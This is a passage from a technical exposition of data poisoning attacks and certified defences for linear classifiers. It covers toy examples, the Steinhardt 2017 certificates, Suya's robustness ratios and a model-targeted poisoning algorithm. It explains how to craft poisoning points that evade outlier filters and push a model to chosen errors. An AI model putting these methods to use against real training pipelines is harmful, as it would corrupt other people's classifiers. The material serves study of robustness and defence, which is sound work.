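The lowest upper bound is U* = 1.3, found in the first round. To get the combined loss that the attack achieves, train on the finished data set. For θ between −0.2 and 0.2 the combined loss is

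(1 − θ) + 0.25(1 + 5θ) + 0.05(1 − 5θ) = 1.3,

because the terms in θ cancel. It rises on both sides of that interval, so 1.3 is the minimum. The attack's combined loss equals U*, the duality gap is zero, and M is exactly 1.3.

U averages 1.3625 over the cycle, so the average regret is 0.0625, which is also what the regret bound gives. Orabona's version of the bound keeps the last distance term, which cancels the first over a full cycle because the model returns to its starting point. The remaining term, (η/2)Σg², is 0.05 × (5 × 0.25 + 6.25) = 0.375 over six rounds, or 0.0625 per round. The bound is exact because each round's loss is linear from −0.2 to 0.2, so the tangent inequality holds with equality. A cruder bound that used the largest gradient magnitude, 2.5, for every round would give 0.3125 per round.

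Proposition 1 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.0625 where the actual gap is zero. The bound is loose because its proof replaces the average of U with its lowest value. A step size of 0.01 would shrink the cycle and the average regret by a factor of ten, but the attack would still be the same 25 points and 5 points. Starting at θ = 0 also makes the method look better here, because U is lowest there.

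### Equal loss, opposite classifiers

The combined loss is flat from −0.2 to 0.2, so the victim's training could end anywhere in that interval. At θ = 0.2, the clean loss is 0.8, the poisoning points contribute 0.5, and the model makes no errors on clean points. At θ = −0.2, the clean loss is 1.2, the poisoning points contribute 0.1, and the model misclassifies every clean point. Proposition 1 does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

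This is a known difficulty with bilevel problems. Stein and Zemkoho (2026) explain in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* that the outer problem is ambiguous whenever the inner one has several solutions. Under the optimistic reading, the inner player picks the solution that is best for the outer player, and under the pessimistic reading, the one that is worst. In this example, where the attacker is the outer player, all clean points are misclassified under the optimistic reading and none are under the pessimistic one.

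A small penalty on θ², which SVMs usually include, makes θ = 0 the unique minimizer. Every score is then zero, so the prediction still depends on which class the software assigns to a score of zero.

The tie arises because every point has a loss of 1 at θ = 0. The combined loss there is therefore 1.3 for any 30 poisoning points, so an attack that achieves 1.3 always leaves θ = 0 among the minimisers. To force the learner to a negative θ, the attacker has to accept a combined loss slightly below this maximum.

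Small changes are enough to break the tie, in either direction:

| The 30 poisoning points | Combined loss | Trained θ | Clean loss | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at −5, 5 at +5 | 1.3 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | none or all |
| 24 at −5, 6 at +5 | 1.28 | 0.2 | 0.8 | none |
| 26 at −5, 4 at +5 | 1.28 | −0.2 | 1.2 | all |
| 30 at −5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | all |
| 30 at −3.4 | 1.294 | −0.294 | 1.294 | all |

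The second and third attacks have the same combined loss and differ in only two of the 30 points, yet one causes no errors and the other makes the model misclassify everything. Nothing in the algorithm favors the harmful side. With 110 clean points and 33 poisoning points, for instance, the run stops halfway through a cycle, with 27 points at −5 and 6 at +5. The trained model is θ = 0.2, which makes no errors, even though the combined loss of 1.291 is within 0.01 of the maximum.

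The simplest attack in the table puts all 30 points at m = −5. The combined loss is then 1.3 + 0.5θ for θ between −0.2 and 1, so the learner lowers θ until it reaches −0.2, where the poisoning loss is zero. Below −0.2 only the clean loss changes, and it rises as θ falls. By the measure in the guarantee, this attack is 0.1 short of optimal, which is more than the average regret of 0.0625, but it certainly misclassifies every clean point. Placing five of the points at m = +5 instead raises the combined loss because they push θ the opposite way from the other 25, but this also helps the learner keep θ from going negative.

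The last row comes from merging the points, as in the two-point result of Koh and colleagues, except that here a single value of m is enough. The average m of the original attack is (25 × (−5) + 5 × 5)/30, or −10/3, and 30 copies of that average give the same gradient near θ = 0. The combined loss is again 1.3, but it is now flat from θ = −0.3 to θ = 1, so the learner might end up with no clean loss. Moving the copies slightly further out, to −3.4, makes θ = −0.294 the only minimum. The clean loss is then 1.294, higher than with all the points at −5, because the learner has to lower θ further to fit the less extreme points.

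As the copies approach −10/3 from the outside, the clean loss approaches 1.3. It is never guaranteed to reach 1.3, because the tie returns at −10/3 itself. Stein and Zemkoho note that a pessimistic bilevel problem can lack a best solution in this way. The upper bound is therefore tight at this budget, since no attack pushes the clean loss above 1.3 and some come as close as the attacker likes. The worst-point search never finds these attacks because, except in a tie, it returns only the two ends of the feasible set.

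### A hundred points against a thousand

Now let n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. The attacker has more points than before, but they make up a smaller share of the data. A point at m = −5 with the full budget adds only 0.5 to the slope, so the gradient at θ = 0 is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the model moves up by 0.05 per round. It reaches θ = 1 after 20 rounds. The clean loss has a kink there, and any slope between −1 and 0 is a valid subgradient. For the remaining rounds, the model alternates between 1 and 1.05 if we use −1, or between 1 and 0.95 if we use 0. Since θ never goes negative, all 100 poisoning points are at m = −5.

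U is 1.1 − 0.5θ for θ between 0 and 1 and rises after that, so its minimum is 0.6, at θ = 1. The combined loss on the finished data set has the same minimum at the same point, so M = 0.6 and the gap is again zero. The average regret is again 0.0625, by coincidence, but most of it now comes from the distance the model moves to reach θ = 1.

This attack is perfect by the measure in the guarantee, but it does no damage, because the trained model is θ = 1, with zero clean loss and no errors. The combined loss of 0.6 comes entirely from the poisoning points, each of which has a loss of 6 and a weight of 1/1,000. Koh and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of maximising combined loss with a small budget. If no model fits both sets of points well, the learner can do best by fitting the clean points and leaving a high loss on the poisoning points.

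No other attack would do better. At any θ below 1, the clean points push θ up with a slope of 1, and 100 feasible points can push it down with a slope of at most 0.5. Whatever the attacker adds, the learner ends at θ = 1 or higher, so the true worst-case clean loss is 0. The upper bound of 0.6 is valid but not tight.

### The threshold at one fifth

The two budgets differ in the slope of U between θ = 0 and θ = 1, which is

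−1 + 5ε.

If ε is below 1/5, the slope is negative, U is lowest at θ = 1, and M = 6ε. If ε is above 1/5, the slope is positive, U is lowest at θ = 0, and M = 1 + ε. At ε = 1/5, both formulas give M = 1.2, and U is constant between θ = 0 and θ = 1.

As ε crosses the threshold, the clean loss jumps, although M changes continuously. With ε = 0.19, M is 1.14 and no attack causes any clean loss. With ε = 0.21, M is 1.21, and placing every point at m = −5 forces θ = −0.2 and a clean loss of 1.2. The jump is abrupt because all the clean points are identical and change sides together. On real data, where some points lie closer to the boundary than others, errors could build up more gradually.

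The same threshold follows from the condition in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that the poisoning points' gradient must be able to cancel the clean gradient at the target model. For a target between 0 and 1, the clean points contribute a slope of −1 and the poisoning points at most 5ε, so ε must be at least 1/5. The paper's formula gives 1/6 because it measures the poisoning points as a share of the whole training set, and 20 poisoning points for every 100 clean ones make up a sixth of the total. Targets down to −0.2, except zero itself, have the same threshold. Targets below −0.2 need a larger ε. For example, θ = −0.25 needs ε = 0.25, because points at m = −5 have zero loss there and contribute no slope, so the attacker must use less extreme points.

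In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) solve a related case for the error rate itself. The clean data come from two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one per class. The model has a weight of either +1 or −1 and a free constant term, and the attacker may use any input from −u to u. They prove that some optimal attack uses only the points x = −u with label +1 and x = u with label −1. Both have m = −u, so this attack, unlike the online one, never includes points that pull the weight back. Using both locations lets the attacker control the constant term. If the attack can flip the weight's sign, the error rate becomes one minus the clean error rate, which means a rise from 2.3% to 97.7% when the class means are four standard deviations apart. If it cannot flip the sign, it can only shift the boundary.

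Fixing the size of the weight makes the model harder to flip. If θ could only be +1 or −1, the combined loss would be 6ε at θ = +1 and 2 at θ = −1. Placing all the poisoned points at m = −5 would therefore flip the model only if ε were above 1/3, and the 30-point attack would fail.

The width of the filter matters as much as the budget. If the filter admits m from −u to u, with u at least 1, the slope of U becomes −1 + uε, the threshold becomes ε = 1/u, and M is the smaller of (1 + u)ε and 1 + ε. If a defender facing ε = 0.3 narrows the filter from u = 5 to u = 3, the threshold rises from 1/5 to 1/3, which is above ε, and the highest clean loss that any attack can force drops from almost 1.3 to zero. M only falls from 1.3 to 1.2, so comparing the two filters by their upper bounds would show almost no improvement.

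## Image and text classifiers behind outlier filters

In the one-parameter example, the width of the filter determined whether an attack did any damage. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues also found large differences in damage on real data when they ran their algorithm against linear SVMs on two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Data set | Task | Clean training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
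| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 pixels |
| Dogfish | photo of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 image features |
| Enron | spam or legitimate e-mail | 4,137 | 5,166 words |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 words |

The Dogfish features come from Inception-v3, an existing neural network for images, so the SVM only has to learn a linear rule on these features. Without poisoning, the SVMs misclassify about 1% of the test images in each image set, 3% of the e-mails and 12% of the reviews.

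### Filters with the true centres

The learner combines the sphere filter, which limits a point's distance from its class centre, with the slab filter, which limits its offset along the line between the two centres. In the plots of the attacks, each limit is at the 70th percentile of the clean data.

In the main experiments, the filter's centres are the true class averages, which poisoning points cannot move. A real learner does not know these averages, so Steinhardt and colleagues call this an "oracle" defence. They use it as a best case because an attack that succeeds even against perfect centres is cause for concern. Using the true centres also keeps the feasible set fixed, as Proposition 1 requires.

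### Two image sets that resist the attack

With a budget of 30%, the attacker adds 3,902 points to MNIST-1-7 or 540 to Dogfish, yet the certified upper bounds on test error are only 7% and 10%, respectively. The highest test error from any attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried, at any budget up to 30%, was 4%. The certified bounds cover every attack that passes the filters, including ones they did not try, provided that the approximations behind the minimax loss M hold.

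The attack's combined loss reaches the upper bound U* on both image datasets, so the duality gap closes. The general regret bound guarantees only that the gap is at most about 0.02 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.06 on Dogfish, when the data and model are scaled so that R = ρ = 1.

A closed gap shows that the attack is nearly optimal in combined loss, although in the one-parameter example such an attack could still do no damage. For these classifiers, the combined loss is a good guide to the clean loss because, except at small budgets, the trained model fits the poisoning points almost perfectly and nearly all of the remaining loss falls on the clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues think this happens because any point that passes the filters is easy to fit without making the model much worse on other points, so the model fits the poisoning points once there are enough of them for doing so to lower the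 combined loss.

Inferring test loss from clean loss is less reliable, especially for Dogfish, which has more features than training images. With n = 1,800, the formula for overfitting attacks allows the two losses to differ by 0.076ρR at 95% confidence. Even with ρR = 1, the difference could be 0.076, which is most of the certified 10%.

Later attacks on Dogfish show that test error can far exceed training error. In their 2023 paper on robust distributions, Suya and colleagues attacked it without a filter and let the attacker see the test images. At a 3% budget, the model misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the training images. The 2017 attack does not use the test set, and test error stayed low in those experiments. But the 10% certificate does not rule out attacks that exploit overfitting unless the learner keeps its weights small enough.

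The image attacks also do not enforce the limits on pixel values, so some of the poisoning points are not valid images. This makes the result more conservative, because enlarging the feasible set cannot lower M.

Steinhardt and colleagues compared their attack with two simpler ones. The first used gradient ascent on the test loss. The second copied clean points, gave the copies the opposite label and kept those that passed the filters. Both were clearly less effective, as measured by training loss, test loss and test error.

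*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) gives a reason to expect little harm from label flipping. In a high-dimensional space, the gradient of a typical clean point is almost perpendicular to any direction the attacker cares about. An attacker who can choose the inputs can align them all with that direction, but one who can only flip labels must use the existing inputs. Hoang estimates that this makes label flipping about √D times less harmful than choosing the inputs, where D is the number of dimensions. For 784 pixels that would be a factor of 28, though the argument assumes that the clean inputs spread evenly in all directions, which images of digits do not.

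### Text and whole-number features

A text classifier of this kind takes a list of word counts as input. If the attacker has to submit an actual document, these counts must be whole numbers, so the feasible set consists of separate points. The regret argument still holds, but finding the worst point becomes an integer quadratic program, which can take a very long time to solve.

Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional word counts when computing the upper bound. This enlarges the feasible set, so the bound remains valid but may be too high. For the attack on Enron, they used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to search for bad points with whole-number counts. IMDB was too large even for an approximate search, so they randomly rounded the fractional solution.

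In the toy spam filter with θ = (0.5, −0.5), the worst fractional point that passes the sphere filter has a loss of 0.914. It contains "free" about 1.59 times and "meeting" about 1.41 times. If both counts must be whole numbers, the worst loss falls to 0.5, for example at the spam message (2, 1). A bound that uses 0.914 would be correct but would overstate what the attacker can do to this model.

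On both text sets, a wide gap remains between the upper bound and the attack. Part of it may come from fractional points that no document can match, and part from whole-number points that the search failed to find. The experiments do not separate the two causes, so M could lie anywhere between the attack and the bound.

The attack on IMDB still raises the test error from 12% to 23% with 750 added reviews, a budget of 3%, even though every added review has to pass the oracle filters. Label flipping failed again, and gradient ascent does not apply to discrete inputs. Koh and colleagues later reached a test error of 29% on IMDB at the same budget with a modified objective, so the 2017 attack was not the strongest by test error.

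For a defender, the attack on the text data is more informative than the upper bound, which is too loose to be of much use. Anyone can verify the attack without theory by training a classifier on the poisoned reviews and counting its mistakes.

### Filters fitted to the poisoned data

A real learner has to estimate the class centres from data that includes the poisoning points, so the attacker can influence which points the filter lets through.

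This changes what counts as an allowed attack. Before, each poisoning point either passed the filter or didn't, whatever the other points were. Now the whole set has to pass a filter that it has helped to fit. With π for a distribution of the budget over poisoning points, the upper bound becomes

Ũ(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max over allowed π of (average loss of θ under π).

This is an upper bound on M for the same reason that U is. But copies of a single worst point may no longer be the best attack on a fixed model, because the copies shift the centres, so the search has to be over all the poisoning points together.

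Proposition 1 fails for a fitted filter because its proof relies on averaging. The finished attack is an average of the replies that the algorithm finds in separate rounds. With a fixed filter, an average of allowed distributions is always allowed, because every point in the mixture still passes. With a fitted filter, two distributions may each pass the filter they help to fit, while an equal mixture of them shifts the centres and loses some of its points. The set of allowed distributions is therefore not convex. The filter may remove part of the averaged attack, so the attack's combined loss no longer gives a lower bound on M, and low regret no longer guarantees that the two bounds are close.

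Steinhardt and colleagues worked around this by drawing a complete attack from the distribution found in each round and keeping the best one. The attack is usable but not guaranteed to be close to optimal.

The upper bound is also harder to compute. For a two-class SVM with these two filters, the search reduces to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve, but only once the division of the budget is fixed. The computed bound is the worst result over randomly chosen divisions, so it would be too low if the sampling missed the worst one.

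With estimated centres, an attack with a 30% budget raises the test error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% and the test loss from 0.03 to 0.69. On Dogfish, it raises the error from 1% to 22% and the loss from 0.05 to 0.59. With the true centres, no attack raised the error above 4% on either dataset, so the weakness lies in the estimated centres rather than in the images or the SVM.

A 30% budget is large, since the attacker then supplies 23% of the final training set. With a budget of 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could certify both image sets as safe. The highest training loss they give for MNIST-1-7 in that range is 0.12, which would limit the error to 12%. That limit is reassuring compared with 40%, but it is loose for a classifier that normally gets 1% wrong.

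The certificate also depends more on the assumption that the learner keeps all its clean points. An attacker who can move the centres may change which clean points the filter removes, and Ũ does not include the resulting harm.

### Why some data sets are easier to poison

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the IMDB classifier's vulnerability to poisoning to the dataset's many dimensions and irrelevant words. These give the attacker more room to place poisoned points that pass the filters, but they don't move the two classes further apart.

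Suya and colleagues quantified this kind of explanation. They ran four of the strongest known attacks, including a version of the 2017 attack, on linear SVMs and logistic regression at a 3% budget. They used no outlier filter, so the feasible set contained every input valid for the application. Most of the attacks did about equally well on any one data set, but the damage varied by more than a factor of ten between data sets.

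To explain the variation, they take the weight vector w of the clean model and replace every input x with its score ⟨w, x⟩. This puts the data on a line, where they measure three quantities:

- the separation, which is the distance between the average scores of the two classes
- the spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes
- the width, which is the distance between the highest and lowest score in the feasible set

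Doubling w doubles the separation, the spread and the width without changing any prediction, so the comparison uses ratios. A robust data set should have a large separation relative to both the spread and the width. The results for the SVMs were as follows.

| Data set | Clean error (%) | Rise at 3% budget (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
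| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Adult and Filtered Enron show that clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Adult, a set of census records, has by far the highest clean error, but its error changes little under attack. Filtered Enron, which is Enron without the 3% of points nearest the clean model's boundary, has almost no clean error, yet its error rises the most.

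The ratios sort the data sets into robust, moderately vulnerable and highly vulnerable groups, but they don't rank them exactly. Dogfish has a better ratio of separation to spread than MNIST-4-9, yet poisoning harms it more. For IMDB, the ratio of separation to spread is 2.57 and the ratio of separation to width is only 0.002, which fits its known vulnerability to poisoning. Suya and colleagues could not run the attacks on IMDB themselves because the attacks were too slow.

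Adult also fits the rule only because the table leaves out the test points that the clean model misclassifies. Over all test points, its ratio of separation to spread drops from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. Leaving out the misclassified points is reasonable, since poisoning cannot add errors where the model is already wrong. But seven data sets, two of them nearly identical, are not many for testing a rule that depends on this choice.

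### The theorem for Gaussian data

The theory behind the three quantities comes from the one-dimensional case with two bell curves and a weight of +1 or −1. Suya and colleagues work out exactly when an attacker can flip the weight. If the curves are centred at −a and a, their condition reduces to

C(+) + ε(1 + u) ≥ C(−),

where C(+) and C(−) are the clean losses with weight +1 and −1, both with the constant term at zero, and u is the largest input the attacker may use. The left side is the combined loss if the weight stays at +1. The right side is the combined loss after a flip, when the poisoning points cost nothing. The learner flips the weight once that is no more expensive.

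Suppose each curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the budget is 3%. If the centres are 4 apart, C(+) is 0.083 and C(−) is 3.000, so the attacker can flip the weight only if u is at least about 96. If the centres are 6 apart, u must be at least about 132. More separation makes a flip harder, and a wider feasible set makes it easier.

If a flip is out of reach, the attacker can only move the boundary. With s for the largest possible shift and σ for the standard deviation of each curve, the theorem gives the error as

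½Φ((−2a + 2s)/(2σ)) + ½Φ((−2a − 2s)/(2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One class loses points to the shifted boundary while the other gains some back. In the example with centres 4 apart, the boundary moves by 0.12 and the error goes from 2.28% to 2.36%. With centres 6 apart, it moves by 0.50 and the error goes from 0.13% to 0.32%.

Poisoning raises the error more for the better separated classes here, because fewer clean points lie near the boundary to keep it from moving. Their final error is still far lower. The theorem is about this final error, which can be lower even when the rise is larger.

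To check the theorem, Suya and colleagues drew 10,000 training and 10,000 test points from two bell curves centred at −10 and 0, and attacked with a 3% budget. As they made the curves narrower, the test error fell under both the theoretically best attack and the best existing one. They also let the weight take any value, a case the theorem does not cover. The error then rose gradually as the feasible set widened, and more so when the classes were less separated.

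For data of any other shape they prove only an upper bound. With the hinge loss, the error under the best attack is at most

clean loss of the clean model + ε · (1 + width).

This is close to evaluating U at the clean model, but it replaces the worst point's loss with a simpler, larger quantity. High separation and low spread tend to reduce the first term, and a narrow feasible set reduces the second.

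The bound is too loose to predict actual damage. Suya and colleagues tightened it by using 30,000 rounds of online gradient descent to look for a better model than the clean one. At a 3% budget, their bounds were 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Both datasets would look vulnerable if judged by the bound alone. The 2017 certificates were much lower, at 7% and 10%, even though the budget was ten times larger. The most obvious difference is that the earlier learner had filters that used the true centres, which shrink the feasible set.

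### Tests of the explanation

Suya and colleagues added the sphere and slab filters to their experiments and found that the effect depended on the data set. On MNIST-1-7 at a 10% budget, the filters cut the rise in error from 7.7 points to 1.0, but doubled the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. On Enron at 3%, they cut the rise only from 31.9 points to 25.6. The ratio of separation to width on Enron improved from 0.01 to 0.11, while the ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18. A filter can narrow the feasible set, but it does little about classes that already overlap.

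Suya and colleagues point out that comparing data sets shows only correlation. They also changed one factor at a time, which is better evidence of a cause. On MNIST-1-7, they kept the clean data the same but let the attacker use pixel values up to 3 instead of 1. The rise in error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 points. Images with such pixel values cannot exist, but the experiment isolates the effect of widening the allowed range.

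In another experiment, classifiers distinguished trucks from ships using features from different neural networks, some trained longer than others. Better features increased both ratios and reduced the damage. The correlation between the rise in error and each ratio was −0.98. Since both ratios rose together, this experiment cannot show which one mattered.

The explanation works less well across model types. Suya and colleagues extended the ratios to neural networks and compared a small network on MNIST with ResNet-18, a deeper network, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 had better ratios (6.36 and 0.24, against 4.58 and 0.10), but published attacks raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the small network.

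The number of dimensions is a simpler explanation for the weakness of text classifiers, and Hoang gives it some theoretical support. The theorem is about linear and logistic regression with H clean and P poisoned points, where the learner limits the influence of each point's gradient. If the clean inputs have no preferred direction and H is large enough, an attacker can make any chosen model a resting point of the training once

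D ≥ 169H²/P².

At a 3% budget this requires about 188,000 dimensions. IMDB has fewer than half as many and Enron has 5,166, so the theorem covers neither, and word counts do have preferred directions. Dimension alone cannot explain why MNIST-4-9 loses 6.6 points and MNIST-1-7 only 2.4, since both have 784 features, but their ratios differ in the expected direction.

Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on these predictions only indirectly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared MNIST, a set of images of the ten digits, with Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format. They gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training images. At 10%, a linear SVM lost 3.6 points of accuracy on MNIST and 6.6 on Fashion-MNIST, as one would expect if the harder set is less separated. Logistic regression instead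 lost more on MNIST, 4.2 points compared with 3.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The same reversal appears at 5% and 20%.

This is a weak test, because Khan and Abusaqer did not measure separation or width and their random errors are much milder than an optimised attack. But it suggests that a ranking of data sets for one learner may not hold for another, even when both learners are linear. Suya and colleagues caution likewise that their ratios depend on the trained model.

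Other recent studies examine single predictions instead of the overall error. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports that measurements from clean training can predict which test points are easy to poison, without running an attack. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) computed upper and lower bounds on how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one prediction of a linear classifier. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two label changes. Individual inputs can be this vulnerable even when the certified bound on average loss is low.

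## Choosing points to reach a target model

In the one-parameter example, an attack with the highest possible combined loss could leave every prediction unchanged. An attacker can avoid this by first choosing which mistakes the model should make. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya and colleagues start from a target model, a set of weights that already makes those mistakes, and then look for poisoning points that bring the learner to those weights. The target might misclassify a tenth of all images, or it might misclassify people in one group and hardly anyone else. The same algorithm handles both cases, because the attacker specifies the aim only through the choice of target.

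### The algorithm

Write θ* for the target model. Each round t has three steps:

1. Train a model θₜ on the clean points and all the poisoning points chosen so far.
2. Find the feasible point (xₜ, yₜ) with the largest difference ℓ(θₜ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y).
3. Add that point to the training set.

The run stops when the budget runs out or when the largest difference, Δ(θₜ), falls to a chosen threshold δ, which means that θₜ is δ-close to the target.

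The 2017 algorithm picks the point with the highest loss under the current model, which favours points that no model can fit. Such points are useless for reaching a target model, because adding a point that the target also gets badly wrong pushes the learner away from both models. Subtracting the target's loss from the current model's loss removes these points and leaves the ones that the target fits and the current model does not.

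The definition of δ-close only limits how much worse the trained model can be than the target, but this is useful to an attacker because the limit covers every feasible input with either label, including the wrong one. Suppose the target wrongly calls a legitimate message spam, with a score of 0.5. Its hinge loss on that message with the label "spam" is 0.5, so a 0.1-close model has a loss of at most 0.6 with the same label. A hinge loss below 1 means the score has the same sign as the label, so this model also calls the message spam. A 0.1-close model agrees with the target wherever the target's score is more than 0.1 away from zero. For δ of 1 or more, closeness alone doesn't guarantee agreement on points inside the target's margin, and for δ = 2 this argument doesn't guarantee agreement on any point.

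### Follow-the-leader

Step 1 retrains fully on everything so far, so the learner in this game plays follow-the-leader, a method that can have very high regret. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, give the standard example. The player picks a number a between −1 and 1, and the loss is za, where the slope z starts at −½ and then alternates between 1 and −1.

| Round | Leader's choice a | Slope z | Loss | Sum of slopes so far |
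|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (arbitrary) | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −½ |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −½ |

The sum of the slopes keeps changing sign, so the leader jumps from one end of the range to the other, and each time the next slope gives it the largest possible loss. After T rounds its total loss is T − 3/2, while that of the best fixed choice is −1/2. The regret is T − 1, so the average regret tends to 1 instead of 0.

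If a²/2 is added to every loss, the leader after t rounds is minus the sum of the slopes divided by t, which is at most 1/(2t) in size. It still changes sign every round, but it hardly moves. After 1,000 rounds its regret is about 4, compared with 999 without the extra term.

The extra term makes each loss strongly convex. A function f is μ-strongly convex if f(θ) − (μ/2)‖θ‖² is still convex, so that f curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The regret bound for such losses takes two steps. First, a player who could use the next round's leader θₜ₊₁ already in round t would do at least as well as the best fixed choice, which follows by induction on t. The regret is therefore at most

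Σ [fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θₜ₊₁)].

Second, the sum of t losses is μt-strongly convex, and one more loss with a gradient of at most G can shift its minimum by no more than 2G/(μt). Each term in the sum is then at most 2G²/(μt), and adding them up gives

Regret(T) ≤ (2G²/μ)(1 + ln T),

which is the bound in *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012). Suya and colleagues use a version that is four times smaller.

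The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature. The proof for this attack relies on curvature, which comes from the penalty on large weights that SVMs usually include.

### Theorem 1, step by step

Suppose the learner minimises its average loss plus a penalty r(θ), for example (μ/2)‖θ‖². Write P(θ) = C(θ) + r(θ) for the penalised clean loss and θ_c for the clean model, which minimises it. Suya and colleagues put all the clean data into a round zero:

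- in round 0 the loss is nP(θ)
- in round t, from 1 to T, the loss is ℓ(θ; xₜ, yₜ) + r(θ)

The losses of rounds 0 to t − 1 add up to the penalised total loss on the clean points and the first t − 1 poisoning points, so the leader in round t is exactly the retrained model θₜ. Every poisoning point already has the weight it will have in the finished training set, so the proof needs no averaging step like the one in Proposition 1.

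Let α(T) be an upper bound on the regret over all these rounds. Regret compares the player with the best fixed model, so the same bound holds for a comparison with θ*. In round t, the search picked the point where θₜ exceeds the target's loss by Δ(θₜ). Taking θ_c as the model for round zero, we get

n[P(θ_c) − P(θ*)] + Σ [Δ(θₜ) + r(θₜ) − r(θ*)] ≤ α(T),

where the sum runs from 1 to T.

The penalty terms could make a bracket in the sum negative if θₜ has much smaller weights than the target. The theorem rules this out by requiring an attainable target, meaning that some training set has θ* as its unique minimiser. On that training set, θₜ has a higher penalised loss than θ*, so its average loss exceeds the target's by more than r(θ*) − r(θₜ). The largest difference over all feasible points is at least the average difference, so Δ(θₜ) > r(θ*) − r(θₜ), and every bracket is positive.

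Suya and colleagues make the stronger claim that each bracket is at least γΔ(θₜ), where the constant γ > 0 depends on the target but not on t. Their argument takes the worst case over all attainable models and assumes that the inequality stays strict, but it may not in the limit. For an SVM with unrestricted inputs, they derive γ ≥ 1 − μ‖θ*‖² directly.

With this constant, moving the round-zero term to the right and dividing by γT gives

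(1/T) Σ Δ(θₜ) ≤ δ, where δ = [α(T) + n(P(θ*) − P(θ_c))]/(γT).

The smallest Δ(θₜ) is no larger than the average, so at least one of the models is δ-close to the target.

The theorem in the body of the paper differs from this proof in two ways. First, the theorem describes the model trained on all the chosen points, whereas the proof covers only the best round, which might not be the last. This matters little to the attacker, because each search already computes Δ(θₜ), so the attacker can keep the points that led to the best model and discard the later ones.

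The other difference is that the main statement has C where the appendix has P, so it leaves out n[r(θ*) − r(θ_c)]. If the target has larger weights than the clean model, the formula in the main text gives a δ that is too small. The full numerator avoids this error, and P(θ*) − P(θ_c) is never negative because θ_c minimises P.

### Two rates, and a limit on both

With a strongly convex penalty and bounded gradients, α(T) grows as log T, so δ shrinks as (log T)/T. In the paper's abstract, however, the distance to the target shrinks with the square root of the number of poisoning points. Suya and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the square root has two plausible sources.

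The general regret bound for convex losses grows as √T, so the average regret shrinks as 1/√T. The appendix mentions this rate as sufficient for convergence. A square root also appears in the step from losses to weights. If a model's μ-strongly convex training loss is within κ of the minimum, its weights are within √(2κ/μ) of the minimiser, so a loss gap of (log T)/T gives a bound on distance proportional to √((log T)/T).

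For the hinge loss, the second detour is unnecessary. Suya and colleagues prove that if two models are δ-close and each has weights whose absolute values sum to at most s, the absolute differences between their weights sum to at most sδ. The weights then converge as fast as the losses. The proof compares the models on an input whose coordinates are all 1/s or −1/s, so it requires negative input values and doesn't cover images with pixels between 0 and 1.

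Both rates also describe a situation in which T grows and n stays fixed, so that poisoning points eventually outnumber clean ones. For an attacker with a fixed budget, it is better to put T = εn into the formula:

δ = α(T)/(γεn) + [P(θ*) − P(θ_c)]/(γε).

The first term goes to zero as the data set grows, but the second does not depend on n. So at a fixed budget, the guarantee never gets better than the target's extra clean loss per point, divided by γε.

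That can be a weak guarantee. For MNIST-1-7, Suya and colleagues built a target with a test error of about 5% and a total clean loss of 2,254.6, or 0.173 per point. Suppose the clean model's own loss is around 0.03, its test loss in the 2017 experiments. Even with γ = 1, no regret and no penalty terms, the formula requires ε = 1.4 to guarantee a distance of 0.1. The attack got there with 2,170 points, which is ε = 0.17. (Another table in the paper has 1,737 points for what looks like the same target.)

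The formula is still useful for choosing between targets, since it predicts that one with a lower clean loss needs fewer points. Suya and colleagues first built targets with a method from Koh and colleagues, which flips the labels of clean points that the clean model fits badly, adds copies of them to the data and trains on the result. They then changed the method to update the model used to pick these points along the way. For a target with about 15% error, this lowered the total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642 and the number of points needed to get within 0.1 of the target from 6,762 to 3,206. For 10% error, the number of points fell from 5,810 to 2,432. The number of points fell by a much larger proportion than the loss, so evidently clean loss is not the only thing that affects how many points are needed.

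### The fewest points that can produce a target

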